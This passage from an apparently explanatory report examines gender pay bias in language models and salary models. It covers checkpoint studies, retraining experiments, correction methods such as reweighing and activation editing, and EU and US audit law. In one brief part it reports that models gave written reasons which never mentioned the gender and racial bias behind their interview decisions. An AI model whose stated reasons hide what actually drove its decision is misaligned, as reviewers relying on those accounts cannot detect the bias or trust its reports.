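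This suggests that a model could propose lower pay without relying on any salary figures in its training text. If each year of experience were worth 2 percent of salary, 0.92 fewer years would lower the proposed salary by nearly 2 percent, about the size of the gap in many salary audits. But those audits usually specified the person's experience, which left less for the model to guess. The effect would matter more when a user gives only a name and a job.

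Guilbeault and colleagues' only evidence on pay comes from Google Images, where men tended to look older than women in better-paid occupations (a correlation of 0.11) and in occupations where men out-earned women by more (0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation). They didn't measure salary proposals, and they leave it to future research to explain how the age difference gets into text and images.

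### Comparing checkpoints

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) is the newest checkpoint comparison and covers the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The team had four checkpoints write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A second model then classified each main character as male, female or neither. That model was right 90.5 percent of the time on a separate set of stories where the gender was known.

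At every later stage, the model had higher odds of writing a female character than the pretrained model. The last column converts those odds into the share of characters who are women, for an occupation where half of the pretrained model's characters are women.

| After this stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the pretrained model | 95% interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
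| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Training on tasks a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The intervals overlap so much that the steady climb from 2.31 to 3.14 could be chance, but the jump from the pretrained model to the later checkpoints is clear. Part of that jump may come from the prompts. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so the team gave it the opening of a story to continue, whereas they asked the later checkpoints to write a story.

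Stereotypes persisted despite all of this. Across the four checkpoints, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times those for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones in the fine-tuning text, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the shift.

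Thaler and colleagues had found a similar shift in the first OLMo. They scored each occupation by how far it was from an even split between men and women. A score of 0.25 means a 75 to 25 split in either direction.

| Occupations | Pretraining text | Pretrained model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
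| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The pretrained model amplified the imbalance in its text. The text leaned towards men in most occupations, but after later training the final model leaned towards women. Their scores in the bottom row are similar because the score measures the size of the imbalance and not which gender it favours.

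As in the newer study, the training data leaned the other way. In the fine-tuning text, 61 percent of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the answers marked as better also leaned male, but less than the answers marked as worse. Preference training pushes a model away from the worse answers as well as towards the better ones, so this difference might be enough to carry the model past the proportions in either set.

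These results bear on the salary audits, in which many models favoured women for interviews but proposed less pay for them. A push towards women during later training would fit the hiring results. Both checkpoint studies measured how often a model wrote about women in each job, and Gadhia and colleagues also measured how varied the stories were and how favourably they portrayed the characters. Neither study measured pay, so they don't show whether later training narrows the pay gap, widens it or leaves it unchanged.

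### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can test whether text causes a behaviour by changing the text, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) restarted four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a point 7 percent before the end of training. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 21 billion tokens and trained the models on the same documents in the same order. For one model, they also tried replacing the pronouns over the last 21 percent of training.

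The result was measured with WinoBias, a set of sentences from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model had to choose "him" or "her" for one of the occupations, and a score of 0.5 meant it followed the stereotype no more often than chance. The score fell at every model size, with little loss of general language ability, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

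Only the pronouns changed, which rules out most other causes. But a model that always predicted "her" would score about 0.5 if the test had equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs. Some of the fall could therefore come from a general bias toward "her" after training on billions of words with few masculine pronouns.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided this problem by asking which occupation a pronoun referred to, and they altered much less text. They used early checkpoints of OLMo 2 and picked sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs. This changed between 0.4 and 0.7 percent of the tokens in a stretch of training, yet the bias fell in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, for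 both stereotypically male and female jobs.

The sets of test sentences were small. One had only 18 pairs, so a single pair could move its result by more than 5 points. Retraining on the same text also gave slightly different models each time, which the team attributes to how the work is divided among many processors. They ran each version three times, including the unaltered one. Without the unaltered reruns, a chance improvement on sentences chosen for their bias could have looked like an effect of the swap. Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that the pronouns near an occupation are the only cause.

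A change to the training text is harder to interpret when it alters several features of the text at once. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of it trained further on Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Latxa often recommended jobs such as waitress to women and engineer to men, although the researchers had expected gender to affect its recommendations less. With the United States as the host country, Llama 2's recommendations were up to four times closer to an even split than Latxa's. Basque text differs from English text in topics, sources and grammar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammatical gender.

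All three experiments are about occupations, but an older experiment altered the training text and measured pay. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors, a mostly outdated technique that a real matching method still uses, on 12 million job advertisements. They represented each résumé and each advertisement by the average of its words' vectors, and matched 10,000 résumés to the closest of 23,501 advertisements that gave a salary. The jobs matched to men paid €26.09 an hour and those matched to women paid €25.28, a difference of about €1,680 a year.

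The team then replaced words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones throughout the text and trained the vectors again. The gap rose to €1,900, but the increase is well within the sampling error, since each estimate has a standard error of about €400. A program could still tell men's résumés from women's almost as well as before, even though the résumés contained no names. The gap must have come largely from other words, such as those describing people's past jobs. Some of it may exist simply because men and women with different careers were matched to different work.

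### Finding gender inside the model

Researchers can also look for where in a model gender affects the answer. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) applies activation patching to GPT-2, which tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The researchers run the model on that sentence and on "The man said that", and record the numbers each component produces. They then run the first sentence again, replacing one component's numbers with those from the second. If "he" becomes much more likely, that component carries gender information that the model uses to choose the pronoun. The test set combines 17 sentence patterns with 299 occupations, making 5,083 sentences.

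This method locates an effect more precisely than any test of answers can, but here it measures only the choice of a pronoun. An auditor could also patch between "Emily" and "Ryan" in a question about salary and see how the answer changes. The result would show where in the model the name affects the salary figure, but not whether pretraining or later training created the link.

Rus and colleagues changed word vectors, rather than a language model's representations, and measured the effect on pay. They trained one network to rewrite the résumé vectors and a second to predict each person's gender from the result. The first network was trained to keep enough information to predict the person's industry while making gender hard for the second to predict. The yearly pay gap fell to a statistically insignificant €180.

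That is the clearest evidence that a representation of gender can affect the pay attached to someone's job matches, but it has two weaknesses. The gap in median pay rose from €0.22 an hour with the original vectors to €0.33 with the rewritten ones. Some of the improvement may also have come from worse matching, since matching people to jobs at random would remove the pay gap too. The rewritten vectors did lose useful information, as the share of people's actual industries that a classifier could identify fell from 37 to 21 percent.

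### The missing experiment on salaries

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to link a language model's salary figures to identified training text. The audits measure salaries without access to the text, and the studies that trace models' behaviour to their training don't measure pay. It is reasonable to suspect that pretraining text contributes to the pay gap, because it has been shown to contribute to occupational stereotypes. But nobody has shown this for pay, and some models stereotype jobs while giving men and women equal salaries, so the evidence on stereotypes may not apply to pay.

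The tools for such a study already exist. Researchers could test every checkpoint of an open model on the same matched profiles to see when in training a salary gap appears. They could then find the training documents that mention a person's pay, swap the gender words without changing the amounts, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. If the gap shrank by more than it varies between reruns on unaltered text, those documents would be part of the cause. However, a small open model might give poor salary advice to begin with, and a result from one would not establish where a commercial assistant's gap comes from.

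## Correcting the data, the training or the output

A developer can often shrink a pay gap without knowing what caused it, but must first decide how much of it to remove. At the invented firm, 5 of the gap of 11 is a direct penalty for being a woman, and the other 6 comes from differences in seniority. Some methods remove only the 5 and others remove all 11, and a developer who chooses a method by its name may not notice which of these it does.

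### How much of the gap to remove

The main reason to remove only the direct penalty is that seniority describes the job. The firm pays senior staff 20 more for different work, and a salary model can close the whole gap only in odd ways. It could ignore seniority and propose the firm's average pay, 51.5, for everyone. Or it could keep the reward for seniority and raise women's figures relative to men's until the averages matched, which would give a senior woman 65.5 and a senior man 59.5.

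The main reason to remove more is that the firm decides who becomes senior. If managers passed over good women, removing only the 5 builds those decisions into every salary the model proposes.

That is a reason to review promotions, but a salary model is poorly suited to correcting them. Suppose that 30 of the 70 junior women should have been senior, which would make women senior as often as men. A model that removes only the direct penalty proposes a salary of 42.5 for each of them, when a senior post would pay 62.5. Equalising the averages raises their salary to 45.5, which makes up only 3 of the missing 20 and gives the same 3 to women who were not passed over. So a model that sets pay within grades should remove the direct penalty and leave promotions to a separate review. A model that recommends jobs or shortlists people for promotion should also correct for the gap in seniority, because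 its output helps decide who becomes senior.

The table compares the options, with pay in thousands. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and recorded pay.

| Correction | Senior man | Senior woman | Junior man | Junior woman | Predicted gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Gender column deleted | 63.3 | 63.3 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 6.45 | 2.4 |
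| Direct penalty removed | 62.5 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Averages equalised | 59.5 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Seniority ignored | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 0 | 11.0 |

### Training with gender, then neutralising it

To remove the direct penalty, the developer trains the model with gender as a feature, so that the other features keep their true coefficients. The firm's model is then 40, plus 20 if senior, plus 5 if male. Half the staff are men, so the gender term averages 2.5, and the developer gives everyone that amount:

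predicted pay = 42.5 + 20 (if senior)

The predicted gap is 20 × 0.3 = 6. A career break no longer lowers the prediction by 2.20, as it did in the gender-blind model. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's gender as an input either.

In their linear example, Plečko and Bareinboim drop the gender term, and the average squared error rises by half the square of the penalty, which would be 12.5 at this firm. Giving everyone the average gender term instead halves the rise to 6.25, the square of the typical error in the table.

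Using the average, 42.5, keeps the firm's total predicted pay unchanged but puts every man 2.5 below what he earns now. The firm could instead give everyone the full 5, which would take nothing from the men. If it did this for its present staff, its payroll would rise by $500,000 a year.

Decision trees and neural networks have no separate gender term to replace, so the developer can instead run the model twice for each worker, once with each gender, and average the two predictions. This works poorly where the training data lack one of the combinations, such as women recorded as husbands in the Adult dataset. Every version of the method also assumes that the gender term is a penalty. If the term stands for something the firm didn't record, such as a professional certificate, neutralising it gives part of the reward for certificates to people who don't have one.

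### Reweighing

Reweighing gives training examples unequal weights so that gender and the target are no longer associated. If the two were independent, the share of people who are both women and high earners would equal the share who are women multiplied by the share who are high earners. The weight is this expected share divided by the actual one:

weight = (share with that gender × share with that outcome) ÷ share with both

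In Adult, women are 33.2 percent of the people, and 23.9 percent of all people have an income above $50,000. If income were independent of sex, high-earning women would therefore be 7.9 percent of the people. Their actual share is 3.6 percent, so each high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2.

| Group in Adult | People | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women above $50,000 | 1,769 | 3,874 | 2.19 |
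| Women at or below | 14,423 | 12,318 | 0.85 |
| Men above $50,000 | 9,918 | 7,813 | 0.79 |
| Men at or below | 22,732 | 24,837 | 1.09 |

With these weights, 23.9 percent of each gender is above the line, without any change to the records themselves. But the weights also amplify any errors in the records they favour. If the share of high earners among wives in the training portion holds for the whole file, wives account for about 1,100 of the 1,769 women above the line. Their recorded income may be a couple's joint income, and reweighing more than doubles the influence of these records.

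The invented firm shows a more general weakness of reweighting, which balances gender across the grades but leaves career breaks as an indicator of gender within each grade. With a threshold of 50, senior women get a weight of 1.5, senior men 0.75, junior women 0.79 and junior men 1.38. Men and women then have equal total weight within each grade, so a pay model that uses only seniority learns 42.5 plus 20 if senior, the same as with neutralising. If the career-break column is added, however, the model subtracts 2.38 for a break, slightly more than it did without the weights.

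If the model predicts who earns more than 50, the weights have no effect. Seniority determines the answer exactly, so a model that uses it still predicts yes for 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women.

### Changing the records

Relabelling changes the outcomes that the model learns to predict. To equalise the shares of women and men labelled as earning more than $50,000 in Adult, a developer would raise the labels of 2,105 women and lower those of 2,105 men, nearly 9 percent of the file in total. The developer usually picks the people whom a preliminary model places closest to the cut-off. A model trained on the new labels will look inaccurate when tested against the original ones, and a developer who tests it only on altered labels won't know how it performs on real people.

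Relabelling is easier to defend when the target is an amount and the penalty is known. If the firm's analyst adds 5 to each woman's recorded pay, even a model without a gender column learns a salary of 45, plus 20 for senior staff, with no penalty for a career break. But if the difference of 5 came from unrecorded certificates, the analyst has replaced correct salaries with wrong ones, so the original column should stay in the file.

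Developers can also remove or alter proxies. Removing the career-break column from the firm's gender-blind model lowers the predicted gap from 7.26 to 6.45. The typical error rises slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4, but only because breaks had helped the model predict who receives the male premium. Removing seniority as well closes the gap, but the model can then no longer distinguish a director from a trainee. Many real proxies, such as working hours, fall between these two cases.

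A developer can alter a proxy by subtracting the average for the person's own gender, so that the column no longer differs between men and women on average. Half the firm's women have had a break, so a woman with one scores 0.5 and a woman without one scores −0.5. For men the scores are 0.9 and −0.1. The penalty for a break disappears. Doing the same to seniority gives the row of equalised averages in the first table, where a senior woman gets 6 more than a senior man. This removes the indirect effect too, even if the developer wanted only to clean up a proxy. The model also needs each applicant's gender to calculate the scores.

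### Constraints during training

A developer can instead change what the training algorithm tries to achieve. It normally minimises the prediction error. With a constraint, it minimises

error + λ × (gap in average predictions)²

where λ sets how much the gap matters. As λ grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, and the algorithm finds the cheapest way to shrink it, which may not be a fair one.

Suppose the firm's developer leaves gender out, keeps seniority and career breaks, and insists on equal averages. The most accurate linear model that satisfies the constraint is

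predicted pay = 42.0 + 14.0 (if senior) + 10.5 (if career break)

Women have more career breaks, so the algorithm closes the gap by predicting higher salaries for people who have had one. A junior man with a break earns 45, and the model predicts 52.6. The 15 senior women without a break earn 60, and the model predicts 56.1. The average predictions for men and women are now equal, but these senior women are worse off than they would be without the correction.

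Plečko and Bareinboim constrain the direct, indirect and spurious effects separately. If the developer chooses to keep an effect, their method holds it at its size in the data, so that the model can't increase it while removing another. The method raises λ until a test on separate rows no longer detects a violation, although with few rows the test can miss a real one.

They applied the method to the census records of US government employees, predicting the logarithm of salary with small neural networks, one for each combination of effects to remove. The accuracy lost by removing one effect depends on which others have already been removed, so they averaged the loss over all six possible orders. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect substantially reduced the difference between men and women, but removing the direct effect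 reduced it the most per unit of accuracy lost.

This fits the invented firm, where removing the direct penalty raises the typical error to 2.5 and closing the whole gap raises it to at least 5.5. The difference is expected, because hours and occupation carry a lot of information about salary that gender does not. However, the census records have no column for grade, so the "direct effect" that the network removes with so little loss of accuracy may include some legitimate differences in rank.

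### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, one network rewrites the data so that a second can't predict each person's gender from it. Rus and colleagues, whose rewritten résumés were discussed with the tracing experiments, used this method on 900,000 Dutch résumés. They gave equal weight to hiding gender and to keeping people's industries predictable, and averaged five training runs because adversarial training can be unstable.

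Rewriting the résumé data reduced the yearly pay gap in job matches from €1,680 to €180, but it didn't remove gender from the résumés. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, a classifier correctly identified which was which 94 percent of the time with the original data and 82 percent of the time with the rewritten data. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

The small average also hides larger gaps within industries. The table gives men's average hourly pay minus women's in a few of the 21.

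| Industry | Original gap | Gap after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | €3.90 | €0.19 |
| Financial and accounting | €3.64 | €1.42 |
| Medical and healthcare | €1.21 | €0.90 |
| Automation and internet | €0.24 | −€1.50 |
| Education, research and science | −€1.39 | €1.41 |

The gap narrowed in 16 industries, by an average of €2,160 a year, and widened in five, by an average of €780. In education it reversed direction but stayed the same size. Part of the improvement in the overall average therefore comes from gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

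Recommended pay rose by €1.78 an hour for women and €1.06 for men. The team counts this as a benefit because the correction didn't rely on lowering anyone's salary. But people benefit only if they can get the better-paid jobs, and the team didn't check whether the new matches suited them. The rewriting had made people's industries less clear, so some of the recommended jobs may have been in the wrong field, where higher pay would be of little use to them.

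### Adjusting the output

The last option is to correct the finished model's output, which suits an employer who bought the model and can't retrain it. If the model predicts amounts, the employer adds a sum to one gender's predictions. If it gives yes-or-no answers, the employer sets a different threshold for each gender. In both cases the employer must know the applicant's gender when making the decision, and treats two otherwise identical people differently because of it.

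Thresholds can also separate people only if their scores differ. At the invented firm, a model with a pay threshold of 50 gives all 60 senior men the same score. To accept 45 percent of each gender, the employer would have to randomly reject 15 of those men and randomly accept 15 of the 70 junior women.

Recommending women and men for interviews at equal rates does not guarantee that the jobs they are recommended for pay equally. *Who Gets the Callback?* adjusted each language model's threshold so that women received half of the interview recommendations. With Llama-3, the jobs for which women were recommended still paid about 15 percent more than the men's, because the adjustment controlled only how many women the model recommended, not which jobs it recommended them for.

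On Californian ACSIncome data with sex as the protected attribute, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* reports that accuracy fell from 81.90 to 81.67 percent after an adjustment that enforced predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that, among the people the model labels as high earners, the same share of men and women really are high earners. A model that copied every recorded income would meet this requirement and still reproduce the whole income gap between men and women, so the small loss of accuracy does not indicate how much would be lost by closing that gap.

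*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing corrections on Adult and three other datasets, leaving the protected attribute out of the features. The corrections reduced unfairness on one measure but increased it on another. A vendor who reports success on a single measure may therefore have picked the one that improved.

An adjustment can also fail to carry over to new people. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, which compares racial groups, finds that predictions adjusted to exact parity on one set of Californians can still show a gap on another. The remedy is to fit the adjustment on some rows and test it on others. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) trains its model on 30 percent of the data, fits the adjustments on 35 percent and tests them on the remaining 35 percent, then repeats this 50 times.

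A developer also has to choose where to apply a correction. Ding and colleagues found that correcting one national model gave significantly different results from correcting a separate model for each state, and they note that there is little guidance on which to prefer. An employer with several offices faces the same choice. If women earn less in one office and more in another, a correction for the whole company could leave both gaps in place.

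### Fairness instructions for language models

With a chat assistant, the easiest correction is to ask for fairness in the prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt with the older models in their study. In one, they asked the model to give reasons, and in the other, they told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither consistently reduced bias compared with the plain prompt. Both worked best on pay but didn't remove the gap there. Because the team measures bias through p-values, a lower bias score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in dollars.

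As a side effect, asking for reasons made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire a candidate at all, depending on how the prompt conveyed gender and on what else it contained.

Giving the model a fair-minded role worked no better in Keita and colleagues' salary tests. The role also included more experience and a standardised way of setting salaries, so the test can't isolate the effect of the role's fairness training.

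The wording of the instruction can reverse its effect. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three small models to recommend job titles to 300 real job seekers. They referred to each person as "this user", "her", "him" or "them", and measured how much each pronoun's list overlapped with the list for "this user". The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest of these overlaps, so 0 means that all three pronouns changed the lists equally.

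| Instruction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Act as an unbiased recommender | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Reflect on possible biases | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Avoid bias with regard to gender | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

The two general instructions increased the difference in all three models. The instruction that named gender reduced it in two models but tripled it in Gemma 2. Mistral's improvement disappears on a second measure, which gives credit for similar titles as well as identical ones. The paper's headline improvement of 74 percent is for age, not gender.

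This measure can give a perfect score of 0 even when the man and the woman receive different jobs. That would happen if the lists for "her" and "him" each shared half their titles with the neutral list, but different halves. When the team applied the same instructions to news recommendations, naming gender filled the lists for "her" with stories about women. An assistant that responded to a salary question in this way might bring up gender with a woman who had asked only about money.

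An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whom to interview and tested four anti-bias instructions. With a bare prompt, the instructions brought bias close to zero. When the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of women and Black candidates. The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the bias.

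### Balanced text and edits inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it further on balanced text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes the usual method for models that fill in missing words. The researchers collected news sentences that contained one of 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name, then added a copy of each with the gender swapped. Applied to pay, this method would pair a sentence about Maria's salary of $60,000 with the same sentence about Mario's, and gender would no longer predict the amount in those pairs.

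Such swaps have reduced occupational stereotypes, but nobody seems to have tested them on an assistant's salary advice. Careless swapping also creates falsehoods. For example, it turns "Women earn less than men on average" into "Men earn less than women on average", and an assistant trained on both sentences would be unreliable on the pay gap.

Karvonen and Marks edited their models' internal numbers instead. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents gender. Then, while the model was running, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

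new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If men's texts averaged 3 along the direction and women's averaged 1, every activation would move to 2 along it and otherwise stay the same. This is the same idea as giving everyone at the firm a gender term of 2.5.

The researchers made the same edit for race. The edits reduced bias in interview decisions to below 2.5 percent in every setting and usually to below 1 percent, even where the instructions had failed. The researchers had found the directions using simple invented texts, so it is encouraging that the edits worked on real résumés. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

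This is the most promising result for language models, but it covers interviews, not pay. The edit might not transfer to pay, because much of the salary gap in Keita and colleagues' experiment came from phrases such as "technical lead", and erasing gender wouldn't necessarily change how a model responds to those. An employer also can't edit a commercial model that it reaches only through an API.

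Born and colleagues did not test any corrections in their study of negotiation advice, and they call such tests the most consequential subject for future work. They warn that any such test has to cover negotiating priorities as well as salary figures.

### What the predictions should be accurate about

A common objection to correction is that it makes predictions less accurate, and every correction in the first table does raise the typical error. However, the table measures error against recorded pay, which includes the penalty. By that measure, a model that exactly reproduces the firm's underpayment of women is perfect, and any reduction in the underpayment counts as an error.

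Suppose instead that the premium for men has no justification, and that the firm ought to pay everyone 45, plus 20 if senior. Against those salaries, the typical error is 3.5 for the uncorrected model, 2.5 for the neutralised one, and zero if everyone gets the full male term. The same correction makes the model less accurate about what the firm pays but more accurate about what it should pay.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing fairness reduces accuracy, partly because they enforce different criteria. Plečko and Bareinboim note that studies finding no loss often require equal error rates or calibration. A perfect forecast of recorded pay can meet both criteria, so a good model may lose little accuracy by satisfying them. But removing an effect of gender that is present in the records will nearly always reduce accuracy.

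The objection does hold for a forecasting model, such as one an economist uses to estimate retirement savings. The firm can keep both models, using the uncorrected one to describe its payroll and the corrected one to write offers.

It also holds when the gap has a legitimate cause that the data leave out, such as professional certificates. An employer who believes certificates explain the gap can test this by recording who has one and retraining the model. If they do, the gender term falls to zero and doesn't need to be neutralised.

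## Audits that discrimination and pay laws require

Few laws require tests that would reveal a gender gap in a pay model. European law will require some developers to examine their training data and many employers to report what they pay men and women. American federal law forbids unequal pay for equal work but doesn't require employers to check for it. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but those audits don't cover pay.

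| Law | Who must act | What they must examine | Number that triggers action | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Training, validation and testing data | None | Tools that job seekers use for themselves |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive | Employers with 100 or more workers, once national law applies | Actual pay | A 5% gap in comparable jobs | Pay that a model proposes |
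| US Equal Pay Act and Title VII | Employers, who must not discriminate | Nothing in particular | None | Routine testing |
| Illinois and California rules on automated decisions | Employers that use such systems | Nothing in particular | None | Routine testing |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Selection or scoring rates | None | Pay |

### Training data under the EU AI Act

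The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment. Article 10 sets the data requirements for each system's provider, normally the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider must examine training data, validation data (used to choose between versions of a model) and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

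The article also covers other problems that pay auditors often meet. The provider must state what it assumes the data measure. For the Adult dataset, that would mean stating that a husband's "income" may include his wife's. The data must also suit the place where the system will operate. Bias needs particular attention "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens when a firm retrains a model on salaries that the model set.

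Article 10 does not specify how to measure bias or how large a gap requires action, so the provider has a lot of discretion. With a pay threshold of 42, the invented firm's seniority-only model disadvantages women on demographic parity but favours them on equal opportunity. A provider could report whichever measure looked better, so an auditor should ask for both, along with the gap in predicted pay.

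These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a salary tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on a new payroll would count as a significant change.

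### Which pay tools the Act covers

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the employment category includes systems that make decisions about the terms of a working relationship, including "pay entitlements". A system counts even when a manager formally makes each decision, provided the manager relies significantly on its output. A firm therefore can't exempt its salary model just by having someone sign off on every figure.

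Starting salaries are a less certain case. The draft applies the rule on terms of work to the period after recruitment, which it treats as ending when the contract is signed. A separate rule covers recruitment, but its examples are mostly about finding, screening and ranking candidates. A tool that proposes a starting salary for someone the firm has already chosen doesn't clearly fall under either rule. Excluding it would be odd, since the figure becomes a pay entitlement as soon as the candidate signs, but a provider could argue that neither rule covers it.

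Tools that candidates use themselves fall outside the recruitment rule. The Commission gives the examples of an assistant that tailors a CV to a vacancy and one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, because the candidate, not the employer, controls them. By the same reasoning, a chat assistant that tells a woman what salary to request would fall outside the rule. Article 10 would then not cover the salary gaps that Born and colleagues measured.

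The draft also exempts some auditing software. A tool that searches anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias isn't high-risk if it has no influence on current candidates. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile individuals.

The guidelines aren't law, but Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expects regulators to start from them, so a provider who classifies a system differently will need to document its reasons. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

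### Why gender is easier to audit than ethnicity

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, including the gender data that an audit needs. It generally bans processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Ruohonen (2024) points out in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* that sex and age are not among them.

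An employer still needs a lawful basis for using a gender column. Consent rarely works in recruitment, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. Ruohonen suggests relying on a legal obligation instead. But the duty in Article 10 doesn't apply until December 2027, so an employer who audits before then may need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination.

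The ban on using ethnicity matters for gender audits too, because an audit by gender alone can miss how far Black women's pay falls below White men's. Before the AI Act existed, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* whether the GDPR needed an exception for audits. An exception would let organisations test their systems, but it would also create stores of sensitive data that could leak, and some firms might collect the data under the pretext of auditing. Their opinion kept changing as they wrote, and they concluded that the choice was political.

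European lawmakers chose an exception with conditions. It first appeared in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They may process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if they meet all six conditions:

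- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
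- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 4a is already available, so developers can prepare for the later deadline. For most employers it is a permission and not a duty.

The fourth condition makes outside audits difficult. An employer that wants an independent check for ethnic pay gaps may have to run the auditor's program itself and hand over only the totals. The fifth is hard to reconcile with frequent retraining, as Ruohonen notes, because each new version of a model needs another test and the data from the previous test should already have been deleted.

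These rules still apply when an auditor guesses ethnicity from surnames or postcodes. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that ordinary data count as sensitive when someone uses them to infer a sensitive trait. The guesses count as sensitive too, even when they are wrong. A gender audit could collect sensitive data by accident. A table that records the sex of a worker and of the worker's spouse indirectly reveals sexual orientation, so an auditor should leave out the spouse's sex unless the audit needs it.

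### Pay reporting in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (UE) 2023/970* (2023), usually called the Pay Transparency Directive, covers employers' pay whether or not they use a model. Employers with 250 or more workers must report their gender pay gap every year, and those with 100 to 249 every three years. The first reports are due by 7 June 2027, or by June 2031 for employers with 100 to 149 workers. The directive doesn't require employers with fewer than 100 workers to report.

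A report gives the mean and median pay gaps for the whole workforce, including gaps in bonuses and other variable pay, and the gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range early enough for them to negotiate. They may not ask applicants about their pay history, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

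The strongest measure is the joint pay assessment, in which the employer and workers' representatives examine the causes of a gap and agree how to remove it. Lewis Silkin says a 5 percent gap within any category triggers the assessment if the employer can't justify it. Compliance Kit's *Joint Pay Assessment* adds that the employer must also have failed to correct the gap within six months.

With 200 workers, the invented firm would report every three years. Its overall gap of 19 percent wouldn't trigger an assessment. If each grade is a category, the gap is 5 ÷ 65, or 7.7 percent, among senior staff and 5 ÷ 45, or 11.1 percent, among juniors. Each grade would need an assessment unless the firm justified its gap or corrected it in time.

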